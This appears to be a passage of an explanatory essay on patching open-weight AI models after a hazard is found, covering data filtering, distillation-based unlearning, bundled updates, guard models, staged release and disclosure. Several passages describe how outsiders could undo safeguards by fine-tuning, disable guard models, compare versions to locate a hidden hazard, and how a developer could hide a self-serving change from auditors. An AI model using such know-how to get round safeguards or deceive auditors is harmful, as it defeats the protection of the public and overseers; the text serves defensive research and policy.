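If the company had removed every document about Odette's trapdoor before training its first model, no version would contain the secret. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with texts on hazardous biology. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training data for documents with at least two of these terms and passed them to a small classifier, which selected the ones to discard. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the main training set.

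Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights, did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing biology. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text undid circuit breakers but didn't give the filtered models any of the hazardous knowledge.

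Filtering can be more precise than this. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one 30th. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. To match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, their billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering alone.

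Filtering the training data prevents a revealing comparison only if the developer does it before the first release. If an unfiltered version is already public, releasing a filtered replacement amounts to exact unlearning, which exposed more of the erased text than approximate methods did in Wu and colleagues' tests. O'Brien and colleagues published both their filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers could test how much comparing them reveals.

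The developer also has to know about the hazard before training begins. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mistake in the filter may not show up until the end of a long training run, and that correcting it can mean starting again. The paper also concludes from earlier studies that removing a whole field of science from the training data can build a durable safeguard, but removing a niche topic doesn't. Filtering might therefore be a poor way to protect an obscure laboratory step.

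A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in the prompt. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested answered questions about hazardous biology well when given a relevant abstract. Circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

Describing the filter can reveal the subject too. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the biological model Evo 2 leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. Readers can learn from this what the developers were worried about without comparing weights. The remaining obstacle to filling the gap is getting good data, which O'Brien and colleagues think could be expensive. The harmless stand-in datasets and tests they used had cost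 more than $200,000 to make.

### Breaking the link between the weights

A developer who discovers a hazard after training can use distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the predictions of another (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) make a model unlearn something, then train a student with random starting weights to imitate it.

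Researchers tried to remove Korean from a small model that knew English and Korean. They trained it to copy the predictions of a model trained only on English until the two models' predictions nearly matched, but it still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model did. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same predictions relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training the bilingual model to copy those predictions had evidently hidden its Korean without removing it.

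Subtracting the earlier version from such a student would be nearly meaningless, as it is for any model trained from scratch. But training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the unlearned model to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. When both are 1, the student starts from scratch. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% as much compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

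It is less clear how well a partly damaged student would hide the change. With α at 0.25 and β at 0, a weight of 0.8 shrinks to 0.6 before the repair begins. Across the whole model, this shrinkage could obscure the small changes from unlearning. But the shrinkage is roughly proportional to weights the outsider already has, so they could estimate and subtract it. The changes from unlearning would still be mixed with those from the repair. Random noise would be harder to subtract than the shrinkage.

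Distillation can reduce a model's quality. With those settings, the general knowledge score of Gemma 2 2B fell by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. *DUET* (2026) reports that students of a model badly damaged by unlearning also lost general knowledge, and still didn't forget properly. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can match its teacher's main score while losing other abilities. Customers may notice such a loss only after they have switched to the new version. They would also have to retrain any LoRA adapters they had made for the earlier version, because those adapters wouldn't fit a student trained from scratch.

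An outsider can still compare the two versions' predictions, since the student learns to copy the teacher's. One of the unlearning methods Lee and colleagues used trains a model to treat every next word as equally likely when it reads text on the unwanted subject. A student that learned this would spread its predictions unusually evenly on that subject, so someone with both versions could search for texts where the predictions had become more even.

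### Hiding a fix in a larger release

Shipping a fix together with ordinary training is much easier, because developers usually combine changes anyway. The refusals about Odette's stagehands would then be a small part of an update that also improves the model's coding and Portuguese. Mixing in even a little unrelated text weakened the traces that Minder and colleagues looked for.

This hides the fix from only some methods. The updated version still refuses to write the checklist, so anyone who asks both versions for it will notice the difference. Erased text may also remain exposed, as it did in Wu and colleagues' tests.

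The main drawback is delay, because if the company holds the fix for its next large release, everyone who runs the earlier version remains exposed until then. Customers who want only the fix have to accept the other changes too, and check that their own products still work. The developer also has more to test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends retesting the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, training methods or tools. The small safety patches that Arif and colleagues proposed are quick to distribute and easy to test separately, but they are also easy for an outsider to study.

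A developer in a hurry could instead mix unrelated examples into the safety training, or train the model to refuse requests about a few harmless subjects as decoys. The decoys would waste an outsider's time but also make the model less useful to everyone else.

### Safeguards outside the weights

If the developer puts the fix in separate software, the model's weights don't change (ΔW = 0). This software is usually a guard model, which screens requests and answers. Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the main model. Tse and colleagues still consider them useful because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give companies a starting point for their own safeguards.

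A guard model that outsiders can download may reveal the hazard more clearly than an update to the main model. Suppose the company updates its guard model to block requests for the stagehands' checklist. An outsider can run the old and new guards on a large collection of requests and list the ones that only the new guard blocks. The guard answers yes or no, so the outsider has little to interpret, but the collection must include a request for the checklist.

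*Divergence Decoding* (2026) puts the unlearning into two auxiliary models that adjust the main model's predictions during text generation, so three models have to run at once. Someone who downloads all three can omit the auxiliary models, or study them to find out what they suppress. The paper also describes distilling the combination into a single model, but that puts the change back into the weights.

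Outsiders can't download or remove a guard that runs on the developer's own servers, so a developer could at first offer a new model only over the internet, then publish the weights after fixing the flaws that users and testers find. The public would then never have the weights of an earlier version with those flaws. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a 2026 post by Thinking Machines, which makes the open-weight Inkling models, proposes this kind of staged release. Access would start with a limited group and widen only when the evidence supports it, with open weights as a possible last step.

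Tse's group, which includes researchers at Z.ai, describes a similar process for GLM 5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Ament and colleagues still used GLM 5.3 to attack Firefox, so staged release doesn't guarantee that the published model is harmless. Some flaws will surface only after millions of people have the weights. Staged release also makes independent researchers and smaller companies wait.

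### Secrecy and auditing

Hiding a fix from attackers also hides it from people who want to check the developer's work. Software vendors face a similar conflict when they decide whether to announce that an update closes a security hole. A vendor that says nothing avoids telling attackers which update to study. But users then have less reason to install the update quickly, and anyone who compares the old and new builds may still find the flaw. Gardiner, for example, found security flaws that the recall notices for the brake controller hadn't mentioned.

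Releasing a fix without announcing it may do little to stop a capable attacker. In Xiao and colleagues' Firefox test, Mythos Preview crashed the old build for most patches without access to the security advisories. But it did have severity ratings and component names, which an attacker might lack if the developer disclosed nothing about the fix.

Many software vendors use coordinated disclosure as a compromise. A researcher reports a flaw privately, and the details become public after the vendor has had time to fix it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) defines the "disclosure gap" as the number of days between when a vendor reserves an entry in the public catalog of software flaws and when the entry is published. During this gap, the vendor knows about a flaw that hasn't been made public.

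Secrecy probably protects a model fix better than a software fix at present, because people can read program code far more reliably than weights. But secrecy about a model fix would have to last much longer. A software vendor mainly needs secrecy until most users have updated, while people can keep both versions of an open-weight model indefinitely and study them later with better tools.

The case for announcing a fix depends on whom the hazard threatens. If a phrase in an email makes a model leak customers' details, companies that run the model need to know so they can update it or block the phrase. If the model gives dangerous advice, a person who wants that advice won't install the update, and may learn from an announcement which version to keep. Others could still use the warning; companies that make DNA to order, for example, could look out for particular sequences.

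Auditors have a strong argument for readable updates because developers publish little about their safeguards. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, one reported testing the effects of tampering with the weights, and none mentioned staged release. Developers may do more than they document, but outsiders can't tell. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that even when companies publish safety frameworks, outsiders can't verify that the companies follow them.

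An auditor also needs to know what else an update changed. The company might train its model to refuse the checklist and, in the same release, to recommend the company's own products. Testing for the refusal wouldn't reveal the second change. A clean, separate weight difference would make it easier to find, while bundling and distillation would make it harder.

Developers could give trusted auditors information they withhold from the public. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to weights and internal states, including before release. A developer could also give auditors a copy of the model without its safety training, for comparison. Everyone else would then have to trust the auditors, who might miss something a larger group of outsiders would have found.

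Cryptography might eventually reduce the need for trust. Casper and colleagues describe "proof of training" methods that could let a developer prove it excluded certain data or applied a particular safety method without revealing the details. These proofs currently take far too much computing to produce for large models. They also work best for simple claims, such as that training included a particular set of data. Proving that a developer trained a model on appropriate refusals wouldn't show that the model learned to refuse the right requests.

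### Reporting flaws in models that nobody can recall

Coordinated disclosure assumes that people can agree on whether a flaw exists and whether an update fixed it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, notes that this is hard to do for AI models because there is no clear line between exploited and non-exploited states. A model may refuse a harmful request 99 times and comply once. The developer could reduce that to once in 10,000 attempts and call the problem fixed, but the person who reported it might still disagree.

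Public records of model flaws are also incomplete. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities on the website of the AI Vulnerability Database, all from 2022 and 2023. A database from the security company Protect AI listed 16,977 flagged models in January 2026, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). But it mainly covers backdoors, files that can run malicious code when loaded, and threats that appear while a model runs. These are closer to ordinary security problems than to a model that contains too much information about Odette.

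Some developers handle security flaws and model safety issues separately. In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Thinking Machines promises not to take legal action against people who report security flaws in good faith, and asks them to keep their findings confidential until both sides agree on disclosure. The policy excludes model safety issues, which people can report to a different email address. Casper and colleagues report that many open-weight developers both intend their models to support research and take part in programs that reward people for finding flaws. But some major developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action.

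Most proposals for managing open-weight models focus on the decision to release them. Tse and colleagues suggest sorting models into green, yellow and red zones, with full release only for green ones. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, suggests that developers might give some future weights only to verified users. Developers have fewer options if they learn that a model is dangerous after releasing it.

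| Proposal | Effect on copies people already have |
|---|---|
| Filtering before training, as O'Brien and colleagues tested | The copies lack the hazardous knowledge, if the filter covered it |
| Staged release, from Thinking Machines | None, though testers may have found some flaws first |
| Weights for verified users, from Centre for Future Generations | None, though fewer people have copies |
| Identity checks and monitoring by hosting sites, from Tse and colleagues | None on private copies, but new downloads become harder |
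| Watermarks in the weights and tracing of modified copies, from Casper and colleagues | Can help identify copies, though further changes to the weights may defeat them |
| Shared warnings and stronger defenses in society, from Tse and colleagues | Can limit the harm the copies do |

Warning the users of a flawed model also means finding the models that other people have built from it. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct these relationships from weights alone, but current methods would need millions of comparisons to map all of Hugging Face. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* instead followed the links between parent and child models, along with public code and applications that mention them. A developer could use such a map to decide whom to warn about an update, but an attacker who had worked out what the update fixed could use it to find models that might still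 have the flaw.
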